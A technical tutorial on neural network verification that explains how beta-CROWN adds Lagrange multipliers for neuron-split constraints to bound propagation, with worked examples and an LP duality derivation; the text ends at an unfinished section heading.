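# Lagrange multipliers for neuron splits and cutting planes in neural network verification

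## The verification problem, relaxation and branching

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, whereas testing checks only a sample. A common requirement is robustness. For an image classifier, this means that changing each pixel of a correctly labeled photograph by at most a small amount ε never changes the label. Most verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, compute a lower bound on the network's output. When that bound is too weak to complete the proof, they split the problem into cases and compute a new bound for each.

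Each case adds a condition, but the fast methods of computing bounds could not use these conditions at first. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool of constrained optimization, made this possible. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attaches a multiplier to each case condition. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does the same for cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the verifier's simplified model sometimes violates.

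### Networks, properties and bounds

A ReLU network alternates two operations. A linear layer forms weighted sums of the values it receives and adds constants. The ReLU function, max(0, z), then turns every negative sum into zero and leaves the others alone. For a single neuron, z denotes the value before the ReLU (the pre-activation) and ẑ = max(0, z) the value after it (the post-activation). In layer i,

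z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the constants, and ẑ⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. The last layer has no ReLU and yields the output f(x).

Verifiers usually check whether a single number f(x) is positive for all x in a given box. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how to reduce many other questions to this one. A requirement that some weighted sum of the outputs exceed a number b becomes one more linear layer, with those weights and the constant −b. Further layers that take maxima can express "and" and "or". For the photograph, f is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its score for a rival label, and the box contains every image within ε of the original in each pixel.

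The answer depends only on the sign of the minimum of f over the box. Computing that minimum is NP-hard because of the ReLUs. Without them, we would only need to minimize a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program (LP), which standard solvers handle routinely.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it settles every property given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by computing a provable lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the property may or may not hold, because the true minimum may lie anywhere above the bound.

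The following network, with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, is small enough to work through by hand:

x1, x2 ∈ [−1, 1]

z1 = x1 − x2

z2 = 2x1 − x2

f = 2·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1.75

The property f > 0 holds on the whole square. Where z2 ≤ 0, f is at least 1.75. Where z2 > 0 and z1 ≤ 0, f equals 1.75 − (2x1 − x2), and since x1 ≤ x2 there, 2x1 − x2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, so f is at least 0.75. Where both are positive, f simplifies to 1.75 − x2. The minimum is therefore 0.75, at the corner x1 = x2 = 1. Checking every combination of signs like this is impractical for a network with thousands of neurons, so a practical verifier has to rule out most combinations without checking them individually.

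It starts from intermediate bounds, which are proven limits l ≤ z ≤ u on each neuron's pre-activation over the allowed inputs. In the example, z1 lies in [−2, 2] and z2 in [−3, 3]. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always active, so ẑ = z. A neuron with u ≤ 0 is always inactive, so ẑ = 0. A neuron whose bounds allow both signs is called unstable, and only unstable neurons cause difficulty. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

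### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation replaces a constraint with a looser one that is easier to optimize over. The looser constraint admits every point that the original admits, so the minimum cannot increase, and any lower bound for the relaxed problem is also a lower bound for the original.

For an unstable ReLU the usual choice goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, the paper behind a verifier called Planet. It consists of three inequalities:

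ẑ ≥ 0,  ẑ ≥ z,  ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the (z, ẑ) plane, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Tighter intermediate bounds make the triangle smaller, which is why verifiers devote computation to them.

Replacing the ReLUs with triangles makes the whole problem an LP. In the example, the LP's optimum is at x1 = x2 = 1, where z1 = 0 and z2 = 1. The real network has ẑ2 = 1 at that point, but the triangle allows values up to (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Because ẑ2 enters f with a minus sign, the minimum uses the largest allowed value. The result is 0 − 2 + 1.75 = −0.25, which is one unit below the true minimum. Since this bound is negative, it can't prove that f is positive.

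Adding one variable per unstable neuron makes an exact description possible. This variable, the ReLU indicator δ, is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. If δ may take only those two values, the inequalities ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ uδ and ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − δ) force ẑ to equal the ReLU's output. The problem is then a mixed integer program (MIP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general MIP solvers can be applied to it directly. If δ may instead take any value from 0 to 1, the MIP becomes an LP, and as Zhang and colleagues point out in the cutting-plane paper, this LP has the same optimum as the one with triangles. Adding −l times the third inequality to u times the fourth eliminates δ and leaves the sloping upper side of the triangle. Many strong cutting planes need the indicators, even though the indicators alone do not tighten the LP.

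### Backward bound propagation

An LP solver treats every neuron's value as a variable and searches over all of them together. Bound propagation needs much less computation because it maintains a single linear lower bound on f, which it rewrites layer by layer from the output back to the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version called CROWN, after which β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are named.

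Suppose the procedure has reached some hidden layer and has established f ≥ Σ aⱼẑⱼ + c, where the sum runs over the neurons of that layer. At the last hidden layer this holds trivially, with the output weights as the coefficients aⱼ. The next step is to get rid of the ReLUs. An active neuron's ẑⱼ becomes zⱼ and an inactive neuron's becomes 0. For an unstable neuron the sign of aⱼ decides:

- If aⱼ ≥ 0, a small ẑⱼ makes f small, so the bound needs a line below the ReLU. Any line αⱼzⱼ with 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 will do, since it lies below zⱼ when zⱼ is positive and below 0 when zⱼ is negative.
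- If aⱼ < 0, a large ẑⱼ makes f small, so the bound needs a line above the ReLU, and the procedure uses the upper side of the triangle, uⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

Every term is now linear in the pre-activations. Substituting z = Wẑ + b expresses the bound in the post-activations of the previous layer. Repeating the relaxation and substitution back to the input gives f(x) ≥ a·x + c. Minimizing this bound over a box needs no solver, because each term aⱼxⱼ is smallest at one end of xⱼ's range. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the minimum is a·x₀ − ε Σ|aⱼ| + c.

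The same procedure gives the intermediate bounds, with each neuron in turn treated as the output (and −z in place of z for an upper bound). For m layers of n neurons, CROWN's total computation grows as m²n³. Nearly all of it is matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics processors (GPUs) do best. On a single processor core, CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

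In the example, ReLU(z1) has the coefficient +2 and takes the lower line αz1. ReLU(z2) has the coefficient −1 and takes the upper line (z2 + 3)/2. Substituting both gives

f ≥ 2α(x1 − x2) − (2x1 − x2)/2 − 1.5 + 1.75 = (2α − 1)x1 + (0.5 − 2α)x2 + 0.25,

whose minimum over the square is 0.25 − |2α − 1| − |0.5 − 2α|. Everything now hangs on the slope α.

| Slope α | Linear lower bound on f | Minimum over the square |
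|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.5·x1 + 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5·x2 + 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.25 | −2.25 |

Any slope from 0.25 to 0.5 gives −0.25, and slopes outside that range give worse bounds. The original CROWN set slopes by a fixed rule, α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. For z1, with u = |l| = 2, the rule gives α = 1 and so the worst bound in the table. The area depends only on the neuron itself, while the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's value.

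In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimized the slopes instead of setting them by the rule. The bound is differentiable in the slopes almost everywhere, so a few steps of gradient ascent can raise it, with each slope α clipped to the interval from 0 to 1 after every step. The ascent doesn't have to reach the optimum, because any slopes in that interval give a valid bound.

With the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle LP, which is why both methods give −0.25 in the example. In deeper networks, optimizing the slopes can do better, because the intermediate bounds also come from bound propagation and depend on slopes in earlier layers. Gradient steps can therefore shrink the triangles while they improve the final bound. An LP solver has to take the triangles as given, since treating l and u as variables would make the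 problem nonlinear. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, the optimized bound soon became tighter than the LP bound computed from the same unoptimized intermediate bounds.

### Branch and bound

Better optimization does not remove the error introduced by the triangles. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that bound propagation and the LP are both layer-by-layer relaxations, and proved that no method of this kind can give better bounds than the tightest such relaxation. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that relaxation exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. It certified only slightly larger perturbations than a method that needs far less computation. The smallest perturbations with which an attack fooled the networks were consistently 1.5 to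 5 times larger than those the tightest relaxation certified. Some of that gap may come from weakness in the attack, but for ReLU networks small enough to verify exactly with a MIP solver, most of it came from the relaxation.

One way past the barrier is to add cutting planes, which are inequalities that constrain several neurons jointly. The other is to divide the problem. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier complete verifiers, including Planet, were instances of branch and bound, a general scheme from combinatorial optimization. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It repeatedly picks a subproblem, splits it in two, and computes a lower bound on f for each part. Parts with a positive bound are removed from the list, and the others stay on it. The property holds if the list empties, and is false if the verifier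 finds a concrete input with f ≤ 0.

One way to divide the problem is to cut the input box in half along one coordinate. This works well for networks with a few inputs but badly for images, which have thousands. The alternative is to split an unstable neuron into two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0, which together cover every input. The ReLU is the identity in the first and zero in the second, so the triangle becomes a line with no relaxation error. Once a subproblem fixes the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear within that subproblem and an LP gives the exact minimum.

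With N unstable neurons there can be 2ᴺ such cases. The smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks tested by Xu and colleagues has 3,172 ReLUs, so the scheme depends on bounds that settle subproblems long before every sign is fixed. The order of splitting also matters. BaBSR, the method of Bunel and colleagues, quickly estimates how much each candidate split would raise the bound and chooses the split with the largest estimate.

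### The condition that fast verifiers dropped

A neuron split replaces the ReLU with a linear function and imposes a split constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which excludes part of the input box.

An LP can use both, because the split constraint is one more linear inequality. In Planet, a satisfiability solver, a program for logical formulas, proposed signs for the neurons one after another, and an LP solver checked whether any input was compatible with them. If none was, Planet discarded that combination and every extension of it. BaBSR also added the new inequality to each subproblem and called a commercial LP solver. This approach gave good bounds and detected contradictions, but each subproblem required running a solver that works on CPUs and makes poor use of a GPU. Bunel and colleagues identified LP solving time as a bottleneck that could grow considerably with the size of the network.

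Xu and colleagues instead relied mainly on bound propagation for the search. Their verifier, Fast-and-Complete, processed hundreds of subproblems at once on a GPU, taking 100 gradient steps on the slopes for the original problem and 10 for each new batch. It ran roughly ten times faster than LP-based verifiers. When it split a neuron, it reset l or u to zero, which made the ReLU linear, but it ignored whatever else the split implied.

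The example shows this loss. Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron and considers the case z1 ≥ 0, the half of the square where x1 ≥ x2. ReLU(z1) becomes z1, which is the line with α = 1 in the table above. Bound propagation then minimizes over the whole square and returns −2.25, at the point x1 = −1, x2 = 1. But z1 is −2 there, so the point is outside the case. The verifier can still use the earlier bound of −0.25, since a bound for the whole square also holds for half of it, but then the split has not improved the bound.

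More splitting does not necessarily help either. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete, using a network even smaller than the example. It has one input x in [−1, 1], two neurons that both receive x, and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always zero, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. When the signs agree, the bound is 0. The other two cases require x < 0 and x ≥ 0 at the same time, so they contain no inputs. Bound propagation does not detect this. It computes 0 − x in one case and x − 0 in the other, lets x range over all of [−1, 1], and returns a bound of −1 for both. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the property even though it is true.

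Fast-and-Complete restored completeness by occasionally returning to the LP. Xu and colleagues showed that it is enough for an LP to check every subproblem that can't be split further and remove the infeasible ones. In practice, their program called the LP solver once the list of unsettled subproblems reached 12,000. If the LP eliminated a subproblem, the program then checked its parent to try to remove a whole branch of the search. However, the verifier still relied on a slow solver, and the bounds on thousands of ordinary subproblems remained loose because they left out the split constraint.

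*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how the leading verifiers still combine bound propagation with branch and bound. It also notes that a plain neuron split may fail to tighten the bound, because propagation does not carry the split constraint along. Propagation lacks a way to account for a constraint while still minimizing over a simple box.

### Weak duality

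Optimization theory has long had such a way. Suppose the task is to minimize f(x) over a set C under the additional constraint g(x) ≤ 0. Drop the constraint, choose any number μ ≥ 0, and add μ·g(x) to the objective. Then

min over x in C of [f(x) + μ·g(x)] ≤ min over x in C with g(x) ≤ 0 of f(x).

The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the inequality is weak duality. At any point that satisfies the constraint, μ·g(x) is zero or negative, so the new objective is no larger than f there. Dropping the constraint lets the minimum run over more points, which cannot raise it. The left side is therefore a valid lower bound for every non-negative μ.

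For example, the minimum of x over [−1, 1] subject to x ≥ 0 is 0. In the form above, g(x) = −x, so the new objective is (1 − μ)x, and its minimum over [−1, 1] is −|1 − μ|. This bound is −1 at μ = 0, where the constraint has no effect, −0.5 at μ = 0.5, exactly 0 at μ = 1, and −2 at μ = 3. A poor multiplier makes the bound loose, but the bound is still valid. The same is true of the slopes α, so gradient steps can tune both together. A split constraint is linear in z, so adding it to the objective only changes a coefficient in the function that CROWN propagates backwards. Wang and colleagues used this property.

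## Turning a neuron split into a multiplier

A subproblem deep in the search has many split constraints, which may apply to neurons in different layers. Some require z ≥ 0 and others require z ≤ 0. *β-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes them all in one form, using a diagonal matrix S⁽ⁱ⁾ for each layer i. The diagonal has one entry per neuron: −1 if the subproblem requires z ≥ 0, +1 if it requires z ≤ 0, and 0 if the verifier has not split the neuron.

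The minus sign turns z ≥ 0 into −z ≤ 0, so all the split constraints of a layer can be written as S⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ 0, the form weak duality requires. In the example, S is diag(1, 0) for the split z1 ≤ 0 and diag(−1, 0) for the split z1 ≥ 0. The multipliers are the entries of a non-negative vector β⁽ⁱ⁾, and they add the term β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ to the objective. This term is a sum with +βⱼzⱼ for each neuron split as inactive and −βⱼzⱼ for each neuron split as active.

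### Passing one layer

The derivation begins where CROWN begins, at the last hidden layer. If L counts the linear layers (two in the example), then f = W⁽ᴸ⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾, and the ReLUs of layer L−1 have to go. CROWN's rules for removing a ReLU all multiply zⱼ by some number, and one of them also adds a constant. A diagonal matrix D can hold the numbers and a vector r the constants:

| Neuron j | Entry of D | Entry of r |
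|---|---|---|
| Active, or split with z ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inactive, or split with z ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable and not split, coefficient ≥ 0 | αⱼ | 0 |
| Unstable and not split, coefficient < 0 | uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) | −uⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) |

At every input that belongs to the case,

f ≥ W⁽ᴸ⁾Dz + W⁽ᴸ⁾r + b⁽ᴸ⁾,

where z, D and r all refer to layer L−1. Fast-and-Complete stopped here and minimized the right side over the whole input region C.

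β-CROWN keeps the condition Sz ≤ 0. Leaving the constants aside, the constrained minimum of W⁽ᴸ⁾Dz equals

min over x in C of max over β ≥ 0 of [W⁽ᴸ⁾Dz + βᵀSz].

Here the maximization over β is done separately for each x. If x satisfies the split constraints, βᵀSz cannot be positive, so β = 0 is optimal and the extra term vanishes. If x violates a constraint, the matching entry of Sz is positive and the bracketed expression grows without limit as the corresponding entry of β grows, so the outer minimum is never at such an x. This form is equivalent to the original problem but no easier to solve.

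The next step exchanges the two operations:

min over x of max over β [W⁽ᴸ⁾Dz + βᵀSz] ≥ max over β of min over x [(W⁽ᴸ⁾D + βᵀS)z].

On the right, the same β applies to every x. For any fixed β, the minimum over x is no larger than the bracket at any particular x, which is no larger than the bracket's maximum over β at that x. Swapping the minimum and maximum can therefore only lower the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The inner problem is now to minimize a linear function of z without any side condition on this layer, which bound propagation can do.

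Substituting z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ completes the step and gives a linear function of the post-activations one layer earlier, with coefficients (W⁽ᴸ⁾D + βᵀS)W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ in place of W⁽ᴸ⁾. Any split constraints in earlier layers remain conditions on the minimum over x until the procedure reaches their layer and turns each into a multiplier.

### The recursion

Let the row vector A⁽ⁱ⁾ hold the coefficients of ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ in the bound, and let c⁽ⁱ⁾ be the constant. They start as A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾ and c⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = b⁽ᴸ⁾. Repeating the step above for i = L−2 down to 0 gives

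A⁽ⁱ⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾D⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾) W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾,

c⁽ⁱ⁾ = c⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾r⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + (A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾D⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾) b⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.

At i = 0 the post-activations are the input itself, and the bound is A⁽⁰⁾x + c⁽⁰⁾.

Unrolling the recursion for a network with two hidden layers shows where each multiplier ends up:

A⁽⁰⁾ = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾ + β⁽²⁾ᵀS⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾ + β⁽¹⁾ᵀS⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾.

The product that begins with W⁽³⁾ is the usual CROWN chain from the output back to the input. The product that begins with β⁽²⁾ is a shorter CROWN chain that starts at the split neurons of the second hidden layer and passes through the relaxed ReLUs of the first. Splits in the first hidden layer need no relaxation because their pre-activations are already linear in x. In effect, the procedure treats each split neuron as an additional output with weight +β or −β, and propagates the weighted sum of all the outputs back to the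 input.

Theorem 3.1 of the β-CROWN paper states the result for any depth:

min of f over the case ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [(a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c].

Here β is the vector of multipliers from all layers. The vector a and the constant c come from the chain that starts at the output. Each column of P holds the input coefficients of one split pre-activation, with the sign from S, and the matching entry of q holds its constant. Wang and colleagues prove the theorem by induction over the layers, with each step going from one layer to the one before it.

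In a deep network, the expression in brackets is only piecewise linear in β. The entries of D⁽¹⁾ depend on the signs of the coefficients in A⁽¹⁾, which depend on β⁽²⁾, so raising a multiplier in the second hidden layer can turn a neuron's coefficient in the first from positive to negative. The bound then uses the upper side of that neuron's triangle instead of the line with slope α, which changes a, P, q and c. A program must therefore add a layer's multipliers before it chooses the lines for the preceding layer.

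### Minimizing over the input region

The remaining problem is to minimise a linear function over C. Suppose C consists of all x within distance ε of a centre x₀ in an ℓp norm. This distance is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes in the coordinates. For p = ∞ it is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, so C is a box, and for p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance.

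By Hölder's inequality, a linear function with coefficients v can fall below its value at the centre by at most ε times the dual norm of v, and some point of C attains this. The dual norm, written ‖v‖∗, is the ℓp* norm with 1/p + 1/p* = 1. For a box it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, as in plain CROWN. For a Euclidean ball it is again the Euclidean length, and for p = 1, which limits the total of all the changes, it is the largest absolute coefficient. The bound for a given β is then

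(a + Pβ)ᵀx₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖∗ + qᵀβ + c.

A program can evaluate this formula directly, so the only search left is the one over β and the slopes α.

### What it adds to CROWN

Setting β = 0 removes the new term and reduces the recursion to CROWN's, with the split neurons treated as linear. This gives the bound that Fast-and-Complete computed. Since β = 0 is always allowed, the best multipliers never give a worse bound than plain propagation with the same slopes.

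β-CROWN requires only a small change to an existing CROWN program. When CROWN passes back through a ReLU layer, it multiplies the coefficients by D, and then multiplies the result by the weight matrix of the preceding linear layer. β-CROWN adds βᵀS between the two multiplications. The program doesn't need to store S as a matrix, because adding βᵀS just adds βⱼ to the coefficient of each neuron split as inactive and subtracts it from the coefficient of each neuron split as active. A subproblem reached after 20 splits has 20 multipliers, however large the network is, and adding them takes negligible computation compared with the matrix products.

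auto_LiRPA, a library that derives such bounds automatically for networks written in PyTorch, accordingly lists β-CROWN as backward propagation "with split constraints", next to plain CROWN and the version with optimized slopes. Wang and colleagues have since merged their own implementation into α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines the optimized slopes and the split multipliers.

The term changes what an inactive neuron contributes to the bound. In plain propagation, a neuron that the verifier has split as inactive has the entry 0 in D, so the neuron and its incoming weights drop out of the bound. With a multiplier, its coefficient is βⱼ instead of 0, so the weights re-enter the calculation, where they describe which inputs make the neuron inactive. For a neuron split as active, the coefficient changes from Aⱼ to Aⱼ − βⱼ.

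### The two cases of the example

The example network has L = 2 and one hidden layer. The calculation below uses the intermediate bounds from before the split, so z2 still lies in [−3, 3] and the upper bound on ReLU(z2) is still the line (z2 + 3)/2.

In the case z1 ≤ 0, ReLU(z1) is zero and the split contributes +βz1:

f ≥ βz1 − (z2 + 3)/2 + 1.75 = (β − 1)x1 + (0.5 − β)x2 + 0.25.

In the theorem's notation, a = (−1, 0.5), the single column of P is (1, −1), q = 0 and c = 0.25. The minimum over the square is 0.25 − |β − 1| − |0.5 − β|.

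In the case z1 ≥ 0, ReLU(z1) equals z1 and the split contributes −βz1:

f ≥ (2 − β)z1 − (z2 + 3)/2 + 1.75 = (1 − β)x1 + (β − 1.5)x2 + 0.25,

with the minimum 0.25 − |1 − β| − |β − 1.5|.

| Multiplier β | Bound for z1 ≤ 0 | Bound for z1 ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −1.25 |

The row for β = 0 shows the result of plain bound propagation. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the minimum is −1.25, at the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1. This corner violates the split because z1 = 2 there, just as the corner (−1, 1) violates the split in the case z1 ≥ 0.

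Raising β increases the value at these corners. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the added term βz1 equals 2β at the corner (1, −1), so the bound rises by two units for each unit of β. This rate is the amount by which the minimizing corner violates the constraint. At β = 0.5 the corner (1, 1) gives an equally low value, and it determines the bound until β = 1. Because z1 = 0 at this corner, the bound stays at −0.25 over that range. Beyond β = 1 the minimum moves to (−1, 1), which satisfies the split with z1 = −2. The added term there is −2β, so raising β further lowers the bound. In the case z1 ≥ 0 the same thing happens with the two outer corners exchanged, and the bound is flat from β = 1 to 1.5.

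The shape of the input region affects which multipliers are best. If the inputs ranged over the disc of radius 1, which lies inside the square, the old intermediate bounds would remain valid and the bound for z1 ≤ 0 would be 0.25 − √((β − 1)² + (0.5 − β)²). This bound has a single best multiplier, β = 0.75, where it is about −0.10.

For the square, the best bound in both cases is −0.25, the same value that optimized slopes gave before the split. The multipliers recover what plain propagation lost by ignoring the constraint, but the verifier is no closer to a proof. Before the split, the coefficient of z1 was 2α, which can take any value from 0 to 2. In the case z1 ≤ 0 it is β, which can take any non-negative value, and in the case z1 ≥ 0 it is 2 − β, which can take any value up to 2. Each case allows more coefficients than the unsplit problem did, but the best ones, from 0.5 to 1, were already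 available.

Splitting this neuron cannot help more than that as long as the second neuron's triangle stays the same. The triangle LP's optimum at x1 = x2 = 1 has z1 = ẑ1 = 0, which satisfies both z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0, so neither case excludes it. All the error at that point comes from the second neuron's triangle.

Finishing the proof therefore requires either splitting the second neuron or recomputing its intermediate bounds after the split on z1. With suitable slopes for the first neuron and no multiplier, splitting the second neuron gives a bound of 1.75 for z2 ≤ 0 and 0.75 for z2 ≥ 0. Recomputing the intermediate bounds helps because if z1 ≤ 0, then x1 ≤ x2 and z2 is at most 1, but the triangle above still uses 3 as the upper bound on z2.

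Verifiers nonetheless often keep the old bounds. *β-CROWN* supports recomputing them, but in their experiments Wang and colleagues computed the intermediate bounds once, before any split, and afterwards updated only those of the split neurons. The bounds were looser, but the search could examine many more subproblems in the same time, which worked better for most networks. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) likewise describes updating only the final layer as the typical use of β-CROWN, because optimizing every layer takes so much computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives an example of what this can miss. In a small network, forcing one neuron to be inactive lowers the upper bound of another to −3, which makes that neuron inactive as well.

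### The same bound from the linear program

The recursion also follows from the LP that older verifiers solved for each subproblem. This derivation is longer, but it gives β its own interpretation.

Take C to be a box and write the subproblem as an LP: minimize z⁽ᴸ⁾ subject to the layer equations, the limits on the input, a triangle for every unstable neuron that the verifier has not split, and the split constraints. Split neurons have ẑ = z or ẑ = 0, as do neurons that were stable from the start. Now attach a multiplier to every constraint except the limits on the input, and move it into the objective:

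| Constraint | Term in the objective | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ | ν⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ − z⁽ⁱ⁾) | ν⁽ⁱ⁾, any sign |
| ẑⱼ ≥ 0 | −ρⱼẑⱼ | ρⱼ ≥ 0 |
| ẑⱼ ≥ zⱼ | γⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ) | γⱼ ≥ 0 |
| ẑⱼ ≤ uⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) | τⱼ(ẑⱼ − uⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ)) | τⱼ ≥ 0 |
| zⱼ ≤ 0 (split) | +βⱼzⱼ | βⱼ ≥ 0 |
| zⱼ ≥ 0 (split) | −βⱼzⱼ | βⱼ ≥ 0 |

The multiplier of an equation may have either sign, because the term it multiplies is zero at every permitted point.

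The hidden variables z and ẑ are now unconstrained. If any of them has a non-zero total coefficient in the objective, the minimum is −∞ and the bound is useless. The multipliers must therefore make all these coefficients zero, which determines ν layer by layer, starting from the output.

For the output, z⁽ᴸ⁾ has the coefficient 1 − ν⁽ᴸ⁾, so ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = 1. For a hidden layer, let ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ be the weight that the next layer's equation puts on ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾. If neuron j is unstable and not split, cancelling the coefficients of ẑⱼ and zⱼ requires

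ν̂ⱼ = ρⱼ + γⱼ − τⱼ and νⱼ = γⱼ − τⱼuⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

A point of the triangle strictly between l and u cannot lie on both the upper side and a lower side, so the derivation gives non-zero multipliers either to the lower sides or to the upper side, depending on the sign of ν̂ⱼ. If ν̂ⱼ ≥ 0, then τⱼ = 0 and ρⱼ + γⱼ = ν̂ⱼ. Writing αⱼ for the fraction of ν̂ⱼ that goes to γⱼ gives νⱼ = αⱼν̂ⱼ. The slope α in bound propagation is this fraction, which is why it lies between 0 and 1. If ν̂ⱼ < 0, then ρⱼ and γⱼ are zero, τⱼ = −ν̂ⱼ, and νⱼ = ν̂ⱼuⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ). Both results match the entries of D.

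Split neurons are simpler. If the case requires zⱼ ≤ 0, then ẑⱼ = 0, and the only terms that contain zⱼ are −νⱼzⱼ and +βⱼzⱼ, so νⱼ = βⱼ. If the case requires zⱼ ≥ 0, then ẑⱼ = zⱼ, and cancelling its coefficient gives νⱼ = ν̂ⱼ − βⱼ. One formula covers all the neurons of a layer:

ν⁽ⁱ⁾ = D⁽ⁱ⁾ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ + S⁽ⁱ⁾β⁽ⁱ⁾, with ν̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁾.

This is the recursion for A⁽ⁱ⁾, written with columns instead of rows. The remaining terms are the constants, which add up to c⁽⁰⁾, and ν̂⁽⁰⁾ᵀx, whose minimum over the box is ν̂⁽⁰⁾ᵀx₀ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign for ν and start from −1, but get the same bound.

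In linear programming terms, β is the dual variable of the split constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes when the constraint shifts. In the example's case z1 ≤ 0, we can replace the constraint with z1 ≤ t while keeping ẑ1 = 0. For a small positive t, the optimum falls from −0.25 to −0.25 − 0.5t, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 − t. For a small negative t, it rises to −0.25 + |t|, reached at x1 = 1 + t, x2 = 1. These two rates, 0.5 and 1, are the ends of the interval of best multipliers. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the same calculation gives 1 and 1.5.

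With the best α and β, the propagated bound equals the LP optimum for the same intermediate bounds.

Little of the argument depends on the constraint being a split. Zhang and colleagues derived GCP-CROWN from the dual of an LP with cuts and found that any linear inequality on pre-activations changes νⱼ by the inequality's multiplier times its coefficient for zⱼ, whether neuron j is active, inactive or unstable. A split constraint is the special case with a single non-zero coefficient, +1 or −1, and zero on the right-hand side.

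A verifier can even encode the split without adding a constraint. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which splits a neuron by fixing its ReLU indicator δ to 0 or 1. Setting δ = 0 forces ẑ = 0, so the existing inequality ẑ ≥ z becomes z ≤ 0. Setting δ = 1 forces ẑ = z, so ẑ ≥ 0 becomes z ≥ 0. The dual variables of these two inequalities serve the same purpose as β, and if the verifier removes all the cuts, the propagation reduces to β-CROWN.

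## Validity, exactness and impossible branches

Gradient ascent on the slopes α and the multipliers β usually stops before it reaches the best values. The verifier still uses the result as a proven bound, because every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid one.

### Why any allowed values are valid

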